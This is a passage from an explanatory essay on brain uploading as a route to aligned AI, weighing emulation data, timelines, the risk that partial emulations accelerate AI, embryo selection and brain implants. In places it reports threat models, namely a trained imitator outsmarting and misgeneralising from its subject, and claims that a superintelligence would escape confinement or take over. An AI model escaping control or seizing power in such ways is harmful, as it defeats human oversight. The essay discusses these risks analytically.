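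| Worm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | about 50% of neurons | about ten complete maps | basic behaviours in a simulated body |
| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | about 80% of the brain | whole brain imaged, tracing unfinished | mostly single circuits, such as one for eye movement |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | tens of thousands of neurons | complete maps of a female brain and a male brain with nerve cord | whole brain, with predictions about feeding and grooming |
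| Mouse | about 70 million | up to about 1 million neurons | 1 cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the brain | pieces of cortex |
| Human | about 86 billion | tiny regions, in patients | about 1 cubic millimetre, with 104 of some 16,000 neurons fully checked | human-sized simulations with guessed wiring |

Wiring is easier to record than activity because dead tissue stays still during imaging. As a living worm crawls, Schons writes, its head swings nearly twice its own width every second, and no current software can follow all the shapes its body makes. This helps explain why a wiring diagram from 1986 has still not led to a working simulation of the worm. Thiergart adds that the worm projects have had few people and little money.

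The imbalance will be far worse in people. Zanichelli and colleagues expect recording every neuron in a living mammal's brain to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. Anyone who uploaded Ann would therefore have a detailed map of her dead brain but almost no record of what its neurons did in life. They would have to infer how each neuron behaved from its shape and proteins, and nobody yet knows how to do that reliably.

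Researchers can study the problem in small brains, where they can measure both structure and activity. A group from Harvard, Google and the Janelia research campus recorded 70,000 neurons in a zebrafish larva while it performed tasks, then scanned the same animal's brain. The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* (2026) argues for mapping a worm's molecules as well as its wiring and activity. Dalrymple suggests growing tiny clumps of human neurons, called organoids, and recording their activity before slicing and scanning them. Researchers could then see whether a model built from the scan alone fired in the same way. An organoid doesn't pursue anything, though, so a better test for values would be to teach a worm where to look for food, upload it and see whether the upload looks there too. Success would show that the upload had kept something that individual worm had learned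 to pursue.

Computer power is a smaller obstacle than data. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a person has, on 14,000 graphics processors at 1/120 of natural speed. But they gave each neuron only about 600 connections, a tenth to a fifth of the real number, and they had to extrapolate the wiring from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain. An MRI scan is much too coarse to capture that researcher's memories.

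Schons expects even the first proper human emulations to be generic, because their makers will have to pool data from many brains. A generic emulation could still be very useful in medicine, and it might have some of the drives most people share. But it would not have any particular person's values, so nobody could vouch for its character from having known that person.

### The virtual fly

Eon's simulated fly is a much-publicised attempt to produce behaviour from a brain's wiring diagram. In the video, the fly follows taste cues towards food, stops to clean itself when virtual dust gathers on it, then carries on and eats. Philip Shiu, whose group created the underlying brain model, also co-wrote the 2025 survey. Zanichelli and colleagues disclose that he owns shares in Eon.

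The brain model has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections, taken from a scan of a real fly. The number of synapses between two neurons sets the strength of their connection. Software predicted which chemical each neuron uses, and therefore whether it excites or inhibits the neurons it reaches. Every neuron follows a simple rule called leaky integrate-and-fire. Incoming signals push its voltage up or down, the voltage leaks back towards its resting level, and the neuron fires and resets if the voltage reaches a threshold. Andregg claimed "91% behavior accuracy" for this model but did not explain how Eon had measured it.

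Eon Systems openly describes what its engineers added. They took the body, with its 87 joints, from earlier research. Software trained to imitate walking flies controls its legs. More than 1,000 neurons carry commands out of a fly's brain, and the engineers picked a few and set by hand how strongly each affects movements such as turning and walking. Vision comes from a separate model, whose activity Eon calls "decorative" because it has little effect on what the fly does. The scan left out the ventral nerve cord, the fly's counterpart to a spinal cord. According to Virtual Fly Brain's *The history of fruit fly connectomics at Janelia* (2026), researchers completed a map of a whole brain and cord in 2025, so later models could include the cord. Hunger, hormones and learning are largely missing, whereas a living fly's response to sugar depends on whether it has eaten.

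Andregg called the result an uploaded animal. The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* replies that the body already had routines for walking and grooming, and that the brain model only switched them on and off. The same body might still look like a fly if it were driven by a random signal or a model of some other animal's brain. The surroundings were also so simple that there may have been only one sensible thing to do at each moment. The foundation would test an emulation by comparing its neural firing with that of a living brain. It would also check whether the model carried an individual's memories, and it regards a model without them as generic.

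The foundation is right that this was not an upload. The wiring came from one particular fly, but nobody showed that the model shared anything that fly had learned, and if memories depend on receptor densities, the scan missed them. The objection about the body matters less for human uploads. Ann's upload could walk using somebody else's software and still be Ann, and the foundation allows that steering a body this way may be fine. Using somebody else's software inside her brain would be much more worrying. Yet Eon expects that a broader range of behaviour will probably require "additional learning" as well as more data.

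### When machine learning fills the gaps

Some uses of machine learning in uploading are fairly safe. Software that traces neurons through images makes mistakes, but a person can correct them by looking at the images. Machine learning is dangerous when it supplies something nobody measured, such as the proteins at a synapse, the equations for a neuron's responses or a piece of tissue that the slicing destroyed.

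Software can learn to make such predictions only from brains in which somebody has measured these things, and most of those brains will belong to other people. Where Ann's data run out, the software will tend to give her synapses the settings that similar synapses had in those people. This may make the upload work better, because a typical synapse is more useful than a missing one. But it also makes the upload more like an average person and less like Ann, and the change would be hard to notice because the upload would run smoothly. As the software gets better at producing a healthy human brain, a healthy upload becomes weaker evidence that the brain is Ann's.

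Many errors would do no harm. One commenter pointed out that people can lose a lot of neurons without noticing if the losses are scattered, but that losing even 1 per cent could be disastrous if it destroyed a small but vital structure. Prediction errors, however, would not be scattered at random, because software that overestimates one kind of receptor is likely to do so throughout the brain. A drug that acts on one kind of receptor can change what a person enjoys, fears or wants, and such an error would be like a permanent dose of that drug.

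Dalrymple describes the problem in terms of induction. With complete data about the physical state of a brain, researchers could deduce what it would do next from the way its parts behave. A trained model instead extends patterns from the cases it has seen, with no guarantee that they hold in new ones. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that a language model trained on someone's diary would probably make up a plausible memory if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out. Such a model can also make up plausible values. An upload's values matter most in situations that the original person never faced and that her brain recordings therefore don't cover, such as being in charge of a million copies of herself.

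Sandberg thinks researchers could tell human-like systems from "humanish" ones, which behave similarly but work differently inside. He guesses that the simplest way to fake a great many human traits is to have them. If the project came close to success, researchers could test whether an upload's responses had the same causes as a real brain's. This is a good answer if nearly all the machinery comes from a scan, because researchers would then know what to compare, but it is weaker if they filled gaps because they had nothing to compare. Sandberg also worries that researchers might keep adjusting a bad model until it fitted the data very well.

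If nine-tenths of a copy of Ann came from measurement and one-tenth from prediction, we would have some reason to expect it to have her values. We couldn't say how strong that reason was without knowing what the predicted tenth did.

### Learning a person from the outside

Wyeth (2025), in *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, proposes uploading a person entirely through machine learning. He would train a program to predict what she will do in many different circumstances, with the help of recordings from her brain and body. He hopes the program will come to work like her mind and therefore act as she would in new circumstances too.

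Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, objects that an alien actress who could predict everything you would do would have to be smarter than you. A program can imitate Ann by producing one action she might take, but to predict her it must estimate how likely each of her possible actions is, which could mean running a model of her many times and counting the results. Training a program to predict Ann might therefore produce something more intelligent than Ann that imitates her well in the situations it trained on, and nobody would know what it would do in others. Wyeth accepts that this argument is sound and that we can't simply assume an imitation will generalise properly.

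His remedy is to make Ann easier to predict by giving the program rich recordings of her brain activity. If the recordings determined exactly what she would do next, predicting her would be no harder than imitating her, and the actress would have no advantage. But a recording from the moment of decision would let the program read her choice directly without learning how she made it, so he would supply older and older recordings as training went on. He would also start from an untrained network, so that if these precautions failed, the program would probably not begin much smarter than Ann.

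Wyeth thinks the biggest obstacle is getting the program to model only Ann. If it has to predict her surroundings in order to predict her, it will learn to model much more than one person, so he would train it in a very carefully controlled environment. The program must also imitate someone who keeps learning, so plasticity is still a problem, though in a different form. The recordings he needs don't exist. The 2025 survey found that recordings of single neurons in people come from patients and cover only tiny volumes. One commenter doubted the plan because machine learning is notorious for failing in unfamiliar conditions. Wyeth replied that the practice and theory are improving quickly.

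Imitation's great advantage over a destructive scan is that Ann stays alive and can say when the program gets her wrong. Researchers could also try the approach on animals first. A commenter on Byrnes's essay suggested filling a mouse's enclosure with cameras and sensors and training a network until a digital mouse behaved like the real one. But if the imitation works, people's main reason to trust it will be that it behaved well in training and tests, and uploading was supposed to offer a better reason. Wyeth would not see imitation as a retreat from uploading, since he doubts anyone can align a more intelligent mind with Ann unless that mind contains something close to a copy of her.

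### Copying without understanding

Scanning and imitation are both meant to reproduce a mind without anyone having to understand it. Byrnes, who spends much of his time trying to work out what particular parts of the brain are for, does not believe scanning will achieve this.

One of his examples comes from breastfeeding. When a baby suckles, certain neurons in the mother's hypothalamus, a small region deep in the brain, fire together every few minutes and release a pulse of the hormone oxytocin, which makes the milk flow. This behavior is easy to describe, but researchers took decades to build a model in which the pulses arise from the properties of single neurons, even though the neurons were unusually easy to reach and the researchers knew exactly what they were trying to reproduce. The model, published in 2008, included chemicals released from the neurons' dendrites, the branches that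 textbooks describe as inputs. People copying a whole brain would meet many such circuits without knowing what most of them should do, so they could not tell when a model was wrong.

Mistakes in copying the hypothalamus would be especially bad for values, because it helps to control hunger, thirst and other basic drives. An upload with a good copy of Ann's cortex and a bad copy of her hypothalamus might remember everything she knew but want quite different things.

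Copying the brain seems easier than understanding it if the brain consists of a few kinds of parts in many arrangements. Byrnes suspects that the brain has about as many odd parts as functions. In the thalamus, for example, some synapses join three neurons instead of the usual two, and one of the three sends signals out through its dendrites. He also thinks the brain can have at most a few thousand distinct functional components, because only about 20,000 genes specify them along with the rest of the body. If he is right, understanding the components may take no more work than measuring all the parts.

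His examples don't prove that copying is impossible. As Byrnes points out, Dalrymple had worked on uploading the worm, knew how hard it was and still had hopes for a human upload. The two also agree that a human wiring diagram is the first step, whatever follows. But understanding would help with values in a way measurement alone can't. Researchers who knew how Ann's drives worked could examine the upload's drives and repair a fault, instead of waiting for the upload to behave strangely.

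Byrnes nevertheless wishes that copying without understanding would work. An upload that nobody understood, and that broke whenever someone altered it, could think like the original person but couldn't be used to build anything else. People who understood the upload could give it ten times as many neurons in the cortex, or replace its ordinary drives with a single drive to raise a company's share price. He expects that people would try such things if the methods became public.

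## Whether uploading could come before superintelligence

Under Premise 2, uploading must arrive before a superintelligence that people cannot control. Based on researchers' estimates, it probably won't, unless superintelligence is decades away or governments stop AI development. Some critics add that trying to develop uploading in time would make superintelligence arrive sooner.

### When a human emulation might exist

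*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo, quotes the conditions Schons attached to his guess that the first human emulation will come in the late 2040s. He calls his budgets and dates optimistic, and they assume that someone has already emulated a brain with fewer than a million neurons, which nobody has done. After that, he expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion, though it could take ten years longer. He allows 20 to 50 extra years for the human brain, which extends his range almost to 2100.

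Schons doubts that AI will shorten this timeline by much. AI should speed up some steps enormously, but much of the work is handling tissue, which is limited by the speed of chemical processes, and dozens of steps depend on one another.

The memo's author mostly agrees, and adds that the generic emulation Schons has in mind would probably also have fixed connections. The case for uploading requires an emulation of a particular person who can still learn, which would come later than the late 2040s. The AI safety FAQ *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* reports an older estimate by Sandberg, which gave 2064 as the median year for the technology to become available. Forecasters may be predicting different achievements. One researcher in the McGovern Institute's article says that scientists have no consensus on what a "good enough" emulation would be.

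More money could bring these dates forward, since fewer than 500 people worldwide work on brain emulation, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. The memo's author thinks that spending hundreds of billions of dollars, as the AI industry does, would make a real difference, but does not expect that spending to come in time. *The Mousing Problem* (2026), an unreviewed preprint, describes mouse and human brains as the declared next targets after Eon's fly. These are goals rather than forecasts, and the company has not yet emulated the fly.

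### Fast AI, slow AI and a pause

AI forecasters usually give a date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as smart as humans in most or all respects. Superintelligence might follow quickly or slowly, so uploading could arrive a little after AGI and still come before superintelligence.

The memo's author expects AGI within 20 years and probably within 5 to 10, and concludes that the forecasts for AGI and emulation barely overlap. The memo exaggerates in presenting this as the view of everyone who has thought about the matter. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a 2026 essay, puts the chance that AGI will take more than 20 years above half. Byrnes, replying in the comments, put it somewhat below half. These are personal judgements, but they show that even people who worry a great deal about AI disagree about whether there are 10 years or 30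 to develop uploading before AGI arrives.

Suppose that AGI arrives in 2033. A human emulation would then be some 15 years away at the usual pace, so uploading could meet its deadline only if AI did most of the remaining work while something held superintelligence back. The memo's author estimates how long that work would take even with superintelligent help:

1. Learning how neurons respond and change would take 3 to 12 months, because each batch of neurons grown in a dish needs one to three months to mature before anyone can experiment on it.
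2. Testing the method on mice would take 2 to 4 months.
3. Scanning a person would take another 2 to 4 months.

These steps mostly have to happen in order, so they add up to between 7 and 20 months. The 7-month total leaves almost no room for surprises. The author made many of the memo's rough calculations with help from Anthropic's Claude.

If people could already trust a superintelligence to design an upload, they would have solved the problem that uploading was supposed to avoid. A weaker AI would require less trust, at least for work that people can check, such as tracing neurons. Its theory of how synapses change would be much harder to check.

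Even an upload that arrived before superintelligence might be too slow to help. The memo's author expects each upload to need the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 H100 AI processors, and to cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. It would run at no more than about five times natural speed. At that speed, it would experience at most about ten years during a two-year project, compared with 520 at Hanson's factor of 260. It could do a lot if it arrived ten years before superintelligence, but very little if it arrived only a month before. Cheaper hardware would help, but it would also make AI cheaper.

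If AGI takes until the 2050s, it might arrive at about the same time as emulation, and extra money for emulation could decide which came first. This is the best case for uploading if nobody restricts AI, but emulation research could also bring AGI sooner. One reason to expect AGI late is that present methods may lack something that brains have. If they do, a project that studies brains closely is more likely than most to find it.

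A long pause in AI development would give uploading more time, but it would have to last more than 20 years to reach Schons's central date, and roughly 40 to 70 to cover the delays he thinks possible. It would also have to exempt the software that traces neurons, or emulation would slow down as well. People might prefer to spend those years on genetic enhancement.

The memo's author finds that early spending on emulation is useful mainly if a global moratorium lasts until the technology matures and emulations then greatly reduce the risk. The author thinks both conditions are unlikely. A very simple calculation for a $100 million investment gives 0.3 basis points per billion dollars, which would mean that each billion lowers the risk of catastrophe by about 3 in 100,000.

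### How an attempt could make things worse

The worry that uploading research would help people build a more dangerous kind of AGI is more than a decade old. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, compared three routes to AGI. Developers could write it from scratch, copy a particular person's brain (uploading), or borrow only parts of the brain's design, which would give what he called neuromorphic AGI. Nick Bostrom had argued in *Superintelligence* that neuromorphic AGI was the most dangerous of the three, because it would be messier than a program written from scratch, and so harder to align, and would lack the compassion that comes with a copied person. Since technology that helps with uploading often helps with neuromorphic AGI too, Bostrom thought that even people who consider uploads the safest kind of AGI might do better to promote AI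 written from scratch.

In 2013 Peter Eckersley and Sandberg concluded that the danger of brain emulation depends on which technologies arrive first. If scanners improve first, people may be able to copy brains they do not understand. If theories of the brain improve first, AI developers can use them at once, while anyone who wants to upload a person still has to wait for better scanners.

Bostrom also objected that AI written from scratch will eventually surpass uploads, so a world that gets uploads first has to survive two dangerous transitions instead of one. Eth replied that uploads would make the second transition safer, because society would probably choose clever and ethical people to upload, and they could think much faster than biological researchers. He added that psychiatrists could screen them and that a dangerous upload would probably improve itself slowly enough for people to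 stop it. But he admitted that market forces might instead select the most profitable workers.

Eth wanted to speed up uploading only in ways that would speed up neuromorphic AGI less. He thought that copying a brain takes more detailed knowledge than borrowing its design, which takes more conceptual understanding. He therefore favoured developing tiny probes that could record inside living synapses, which he considered almost indispensable for uploading. But he also expected the probes to help neuroscientists work out what neural circuits do, so it is unclear how much of an advantage they would give uploading over neuromorphic AGI.

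*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* generalizes the worry. It grants that a faithful upload would be very helpful and well worth its own risks, but objects to what researchers would produce while developing one.

The argument starts from the fact that many features of a brain contribute to intelligence, and some are much harder to measure or model than others. Researchers will master them gradually and unevenly. Scientific projects rarely go through the first 95 per cent of their work with no data and then get everything at once. For years, then, people will be able to emulate parts of a brain but not a whole one. The author defines partial brain emulation broadly. It need not speak or think, and the term covers an accurate long-term model of a single neuron and even the tools for making one.

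AI developers would then take what they could use. They have the staff and equipment to turn ideas about intelligence into working systems, and they don't need the result to resemble a particular person. The author thinks this has already happened with AI safety research. Researchers who hoped to make AI safe had to study how powerful AI might work, and developers used their published work to make AI more powerful.

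An upload has human values only if its makers get nearly everything right, while a system can become more capable with only some of the brain's methods. Research that stops partway is therefore likely to produce capable systems that lack human values. The author estimates that solving between 5 and 95 per cent of the problems would be quite bad, and that a typical project that makes any progress will end up in that range.

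The essay's main example of a company waiting for such results is Flourish. *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the company raised $500 million, about a fifth of it from Bezos, at a valuation of $2.5 billion. Flourish plans a neuroscience laboratory with electron microscopes to study structures called cortical columns, and it reportedly expects a breakthrough within five years. The essay quotes one of Flourish's neuroscientists on finding the brain's "core algorithm", but Deutscher describes the more modest aim of building AI that uses less than a tenth of the power.

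Flourish is not trying to upload anyone, but it would have good reason to use any better scanner or neuron model that an uploading project published. It also wants to sell a model that learns continuously. Known uploading methods leave out learning, so a team that worked out how to make uploads learn might also solve Flourish's problem.

An uploading project could try to avoid helping AI developers, and the essay's author considers several ways of doing so:

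- **Secrecy.** A single project could keep everything to itself until it had a finished upload. But the work would take many years, and people who left would take their knowledge with them. Even the news that a method works would help others to reproduce it.
- **Copying without understanding.** The team could avoid learning how the brain works. But anyone who can copy a whole brain can also copy a small piece of cortex, which somebody else could then train.
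- **Leaving out learning.** The team could model only the brain's fast electrical signals. The author expects the result to be about as useful as a modern language model, which people already have.
- **Filling gaps with machine learning.** This would show AI developers how to make a capable system out of an incomplete copy.

These replies are persuasive if partial emulations are useful for building AI, but there is little evidence that they are. The author, who has no expertise in neuroscience, concedes that AI has not taken much from the study of brains so far, and says this is because neuroscience has not advanced far enough. That may be true, but it means the historical record doesn't support the argument. A commenter pointed out that developers can already see every activation inside a language model and still have no theory of intelligence. The author answered that developers wouldn't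 need a theory, because they could take an emulated mouse brain, multiply its cortex and train the result. No one knows whether that would work, because no mouse brain has been emulated yet.

The same commenter thought that leaks would hardly matter, because either governments would ban AI research or AI companies would build superintelligence without help from brain research. The author replied that a ban would be hardest to enforce on people who work with ideas and small computers, and that uploading research would supply them with ideas. The plan also assumes that an upload can do something that AI cannot yet do, such as quickly making itself more intelligent. If so, the project will at some point have given a computer an ability that AI developers want and do not have.

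That last point is strongest against uploads meant to outthink AI. An upload with no special abilities would give AI developers less they could use, though it would also be less able to stop them. It could still be valuable if people had better reasons to trust it than to trust an AI.

The author accepts that a crash uploading project could make sense in some circumstances. For example, Flourish, or a similar group called Astera Neuro, might work out the dangerous algorithms without yet having used them to build a dangerous AI. An uploading project would then have little left to reveal, and might finish quickly by adding a map of a human brain. The case against uploading research would also weaken if partial emulations were much harder to exploit than the author expects, or if an upload that cannot learn turned out to be useful and fairly easy to make.

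### Whether a map of the brain would help AI

Byrnes agrees that a project aimed at true human uploads would probably do harm, but he makes an exception for connectomics, the mapping of the brain's wiring. He defended it in his 2023 essay *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* and again in the comments on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*.

His reason is that different parts of the brain matter for different things. He thinks the cortex runs one large and fairly uniform learning algorithm, which is what AI developers would want. They would learn little new about it from a map of the whole brain, because thousands of smaller studies have already examined pieces of cortex. A wiring map also records only one moment, so at best it could show what an animal knew. Language models are already very good at applying existing knowledge, so AI developers would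 gain more from learning how a brain works out something new.

The core of people's innate drives lies in what Byrnes calls the Steering Subsystem. It has a few thousand small groups of neurons, each with a different function, such as tracking loneliness. Biologists characterise about ten of these groups a year, so at the present rate they would need centuries to characterise them all. A map could show them which groups to study first. Byrnes hopes they would learn enough about compassion, for instance, to give an AI something like it.

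If Byrnes is right, mapping brains would help alignment more than it would help build AI. It would also supply the wiring diagram that any upload needs, but he doubts that anyone could use the diagram without understanding the brain's algorithms. Even the fastest modern computer, he says, cannot simulate the individual transistors of *Pong*, a video game from 1972, in real time. So the mapping research he considers fairly safe would not produce an upload by itself, and he and the essay's author both fear the further research needed to produce one.

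The essay's author is only slightly persuaded about the maps. Many people have said that their work would speed up AI a little and make it much safer, and funders have often been unable to tell when they were wrong. The author compares funders to customers at a used-car lot that probably has a good deal somewhere, though nobody can tell which car it is. Byrnes replies that past failures justify suspicion, but that each proposal still needs to be judged on its merits because publishing anything useful about alignment carries some small risk of speeding up AI.

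They also disagree about timing. Byrnes expects a bare-bones human wiring map in about 2040, or in 2050 or later if money is short or technical problems arise. That would be too late if AGI arrives in the early 2030s, but researchers could use the map if AGI took longer. The essay's author expects AGI to take longer, but would not give up even two years of a 30-year pause for an extra 0.1 per cent chance of solving alignment within ten years.

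### The chance of success a project would need

The disagreement is partly about numbers, so it helps to try some. The ones below are purely illustrative. Suppose that the chance of a catastrophe from AI is 30 per cent if nobody tries to upload anyone. A successful uploading project would cut it to 10 per cent. A failed one would raise it to 32 per cent, because AI developers would use its results. If the project's chance of success is p, the risk with the project, in percentage points, is

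10p + 32(1 − p) = 32 − 22p.

The project lowers the overall risk only if this is less than 30, so p must exceed 2/22, or about 9 per cent. More generally, if success removes b points of risk and failure adds h points, the project is worth attempting only if p exceeds h/(b + h). With b fixed at 20, the threshold changes with h as follows.

| Risk added by failure (percentage points) | Chance of success needed |
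|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.4% |
| 1 | 4.8% |
| 2 | 9.1% |
| 5 | 20% |
| 10 | 33% |

The project succeeds if a faithful upload exists in time to help, so p, the chance of success, is the product of two chances. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that superintelligence does not arrive before 2050, and a 30 per cent chance that the project would have a faithful upload by then. Then p is only 3 per cent, and the project is worth attempting only if failure would add less than about 0.6 points. If a pause raised the first chance to 70 per cent, p would be 21 per cent, and the project would be worth attempting if failure added less than about 5.3 points.

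A pause would probably change h too. When AI companies are advancing quickly without help from neuroscience, a leaked model of a neuron may add very little risk. During a pause, the same leak could let someone get around the restrictions. A pause therefore improves the project's chance of success but makes its failure more dangerous, and the added danger could outweigh the improved chance.

A team that fails just short of a working upload will have taught AI developers a great deal, far more than one that gives up after a year. Extra funding would probably raise both the chance of success and the damage from failure, so a bigger project is not necessarily better.

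## Augmenting living people instead

A pause long enough for uploading would also be long enough for a generation of children to grow up, and some people would rather use it to raise humans clever enough to solve alignment. Others don't want to wait that long and hope to connect living brains to AI. Neither approach copies a person, so neither depends on premise 1 or raises the worry behind premise 3 that a person's values might get lost in the copying. The other premises still apply in some form.

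### Raising more capable people

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that governments must stop anyone from developing more powerful AI. A halt would not solve alignment by itself, and they favour using the time to make people smarter. They think today's researchers are too ready to believe in plans that won't work, which is dangerous if humanity gets only one try. Smarter people might know when a plan was bad. Someone would still have to design an AI's values, but, as with the plan to run a few uploaded researchers fast, the people doing it may be better at it.

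The simplest method is embryo selection. A couple makes several embryos by in vitro fertilisation, a laboratory reads their DNA, and software adds up the small effects of many genetic variants to give each embryo a score. The couple then uses the embryo with the highest score. The expected gain in IQ points, compared with picking an embryo at random, is roughly

i(n) × 15 × √(R²/2).

Here i(n) is how far, in standard deviations, the best of n random draws tends to exceed the average, and R² is the share of the variation in IQ between people that the score predicts. IQ has a standard deviation of 15. The formula divides by two because siblings differ genetically only about half as much as strangers.

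| Embryos to choose from | Gain if R² = 0.05 | Gain if R² = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 points | 4.2 points |
| 10 | 3.6 points | 11.5 points |
| 100 | 5.9 points | 18.8 points |
| 1,000 | 7.7 points | 24.3 points |

The right-hand column matches the estimates in Shulman and Bostrom's 2014 paper *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, and it assumes a score about as good as one could ever be. Real scores have been much worse. In 2019 Karavani and colleagues estimated a gain of about 2.5 points using the scores of the time. Scores have improved since, but few couples get more than about ten embryos, and choosing among hundreds would probably require making human eggs from stem cells, which nobody can yet do.

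Even a modest rise of 11.5 points in a group's average, with the same spread, would put about nine times as many of its members above 145. But a pause that depends on a few brilliant people needs larger gains. Shulman and Bostrom also considered repeating the selection in a laboratory, by growing eggs and sperm from the chosen embryo's stem cells, combining them and choosing again. Five rounds of picking the best of ten might add a total of 65 points. In *How to Make Superbabies* (2025), the pseudonymous writers GeneSmith and kman prefer gene editing, which would change many variants at once instead of relying on chance to combine them. Each variant has a very small effect, so editors would need to change hundreds of them and know which ones affect intelligence and which are merely inherited alongside those that do.

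Nobody knows whether the effects would keep adding up so far outside the normal range, or how an IQ of 180 would affect someone's ability to align an AI. A mistake might also take years to show, and a child would have to live with it.

The children would then need time to grow up. If a laboratory chose the first embryos in 2030, the children would turn 25 in 2055, some years after Schons's central date for a human emulation. The more powerful methods would have to be invented first. GeneSmith and kman had earlier proposed editing the brain cells of living adults, which would avoid the wait for children to grow up. But the editing machinery would have to be delivered safely into a great many brain cells, and editing genes that act while the brain is forming may have little effect in an adult.

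The genetic route therefore needs at least as long a pause as uploading does. One clear advantage is that a programme stopped halfway would leave behind some slightly cleverer people and hardly anything an AI developer could use. This makes it much easier to meet the requirement in premise 2 that the research must not bring superintelligence closer, which is the harder half of that premise for uploading. Premise 4 is easier too, since the children would think at human speed and could not edit their own minds. But they would have their own values, not anyone else's. Clever people founded the AI companies, and a cleverer generation might decide to end the pause.

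### Merging with the machine

Musk founded Neuralink in 2016 to develop brain-computer interfaces, devices that carry signals between a brain and a computer. *The Merge* (Vance) describes Musk's belief that humans and machines may one day become one. His argument is about bandwidth, the amount of information a channel carries per second. In a 2018 interview quoted in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024), Musk said that fingers are too slow for communicating with a computer, and that Neuralink's long-term purpose was to create a channel with enough bandwidth for people to live in symbiosis with AI.

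Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, made a more cautious case in his 2023 essay on techno-optimism. He wanted to speed up technologies that protect people without concentrating power, and he thought humans and computers would have to cooperate much more closely. A brain-computer interface could cut the delay between a person and a computer from seconds to milliseconds, and save much of the mental effort of getting the computer to find facts, make suggestions or carry out a plan. Biological improvements to the brain might follow, and perhaps eventually uploading. ForkLog reports that he wants people to keep real influence over the world instead of living as pets.

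Trent McConaghy, the entrepreneur behind the data project Ocean Protocol, goes furthest in *bci/acc*. He dismisses the other responses to superintelligence, arguing that a clever enough AI will escape any confinement, that nobody can slow its development, and that users will always find ways around rules added to a finished system. He concludes that humans need a "competitive substrate", meaning hardware on which they can match the AI. He would start with things people might buy anyway, such as glasses that show subtitles, silent messaging by thought and a searchable record of everything the wearer has seen. Customers would want more and would eventually accept implants. The silicon part of each person's mind would then grow with every new generation of device until it greatly outweighed the biological part, which people would eventually do without.

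At that point the person has become an upload, and premises 1 and 3 apply again. In the slides, McConaghy says the silicon was "still you" all along, by analogy with the way a bicycle comes to feel like part of its rider. But a rider who loses her bicycle still has her values. Silicon that replaced her brain would have to take over whatever her brain was doing. *Research direction be the AGI you want to see in the world* describes one way this might happen. Surgeons would connect electrodes in a brain to an artificial neural network, and engineers would train the network to predict the brain's activity and write activity back. The network might gradually take on the work of the neurons. The essay's authors call the idea highly speculative and are not neuroscientists. The network would also be learning the person from the outside, with the same uncertainty about what it would do in situations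 it hadn't trained on.

Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded, takes its name from the same ambition. Observer's *Sam Altman’s Latest Startup Takes On Elon Musk’s Neuralink* (2026) reports that it raised $252 million in its first round, partly from OpenAI, which will also help it build AI models. OpenAI is itself developing the AI that Merge's customers would have to keep up with. Merge hopes to avoid implants in brain tissue by using molecules to connect with neurons and ultrasound to carry the signals. The company expects this to take "decades rather than years", which is a problem for anyone who hopes that interfaces will arrive before superintelligence.

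Even if interfaces came first, people might not keep up for long. 80,000 Hours opens its interview with Buterin with the worry that whoever first found an improvement could turn it on immediately, use it to find all the others and take over. People with implants would be slow to catch up if each improvement required another operation.

### What implants can do so far

Neuralink had implanted 21 people by the end of January 2026, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), which compiles the company's own announcements. By November the number had passed 30. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the US Food and Drug Administration had just let the company begin a pivotal trial, which can lead to approval for sale. The implant remains experimental. The trial is for people with paralysis, and surgeons don't yet offer the implant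 to healthy people who want to think faster.

The devices help the people who have them a great deal. A man with ALS, a disease that causes gradual paralysis, used a speech implant from the University of California, Davis on his own every day for two years with 99 per cent accuracy, and he works full time (Constantin, 2026, *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy*). Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* describes a participant who used a different system to type 22 words a minute, with 1.6 per cent of them wrong. Some of Neuralink's participants have typed up to 40 words a minute.

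Neuralink also measures how fast people can pick targets on a screen. Tesla Mag reports that able-bodied people using a mouse manage 8 to 10 bits a second. Several participants have reached that range with their implants, and one passed 10 bits in his first week. The best result in a Stanford study published in 2017 was 3.7 bits a second, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. The same article reports Musk's prediction that the record would rise by orders of magnitude in the coming years.

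So far, brain implants have only been catching up with the computer mouse. ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?* reports that Neuralink's first patient reached 9.51 bits a second with only 15 per cent of his electrodes working. This suggests that the number of electrodes is not what limits cursor control, though more electrodes may still help with harder tasks, such as decoding speech. The software is also improving, and The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours* reports that the company now trains it on more than 50,000 hours of participants' recordings.

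Paradromics, a rival company, claims a far higher rate in *Think Fast*, more than 200 bits a second on a test it designed. Sheep listened to sounds while software identified those sounds from their brain activity. The result therefore measures how much the device can read, not how quickly a person could decide what to send.

### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, estimate that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits of information a second. For example, a very good typist produces 120 words a minute, which is ten letters a second at five letters a word. English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit, so she transmits about 10 bits a second. They don't count how hard she hits the keys, because it doesn't change the text. By the same method, someone producing 40 words a minute through an implant transmits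 a little over 3 bits a second.

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | about 5 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Playing StarCraft, a fast computer game, professionally | 10 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | about 18 |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 |
| Recognising objects | 30 to 50 |

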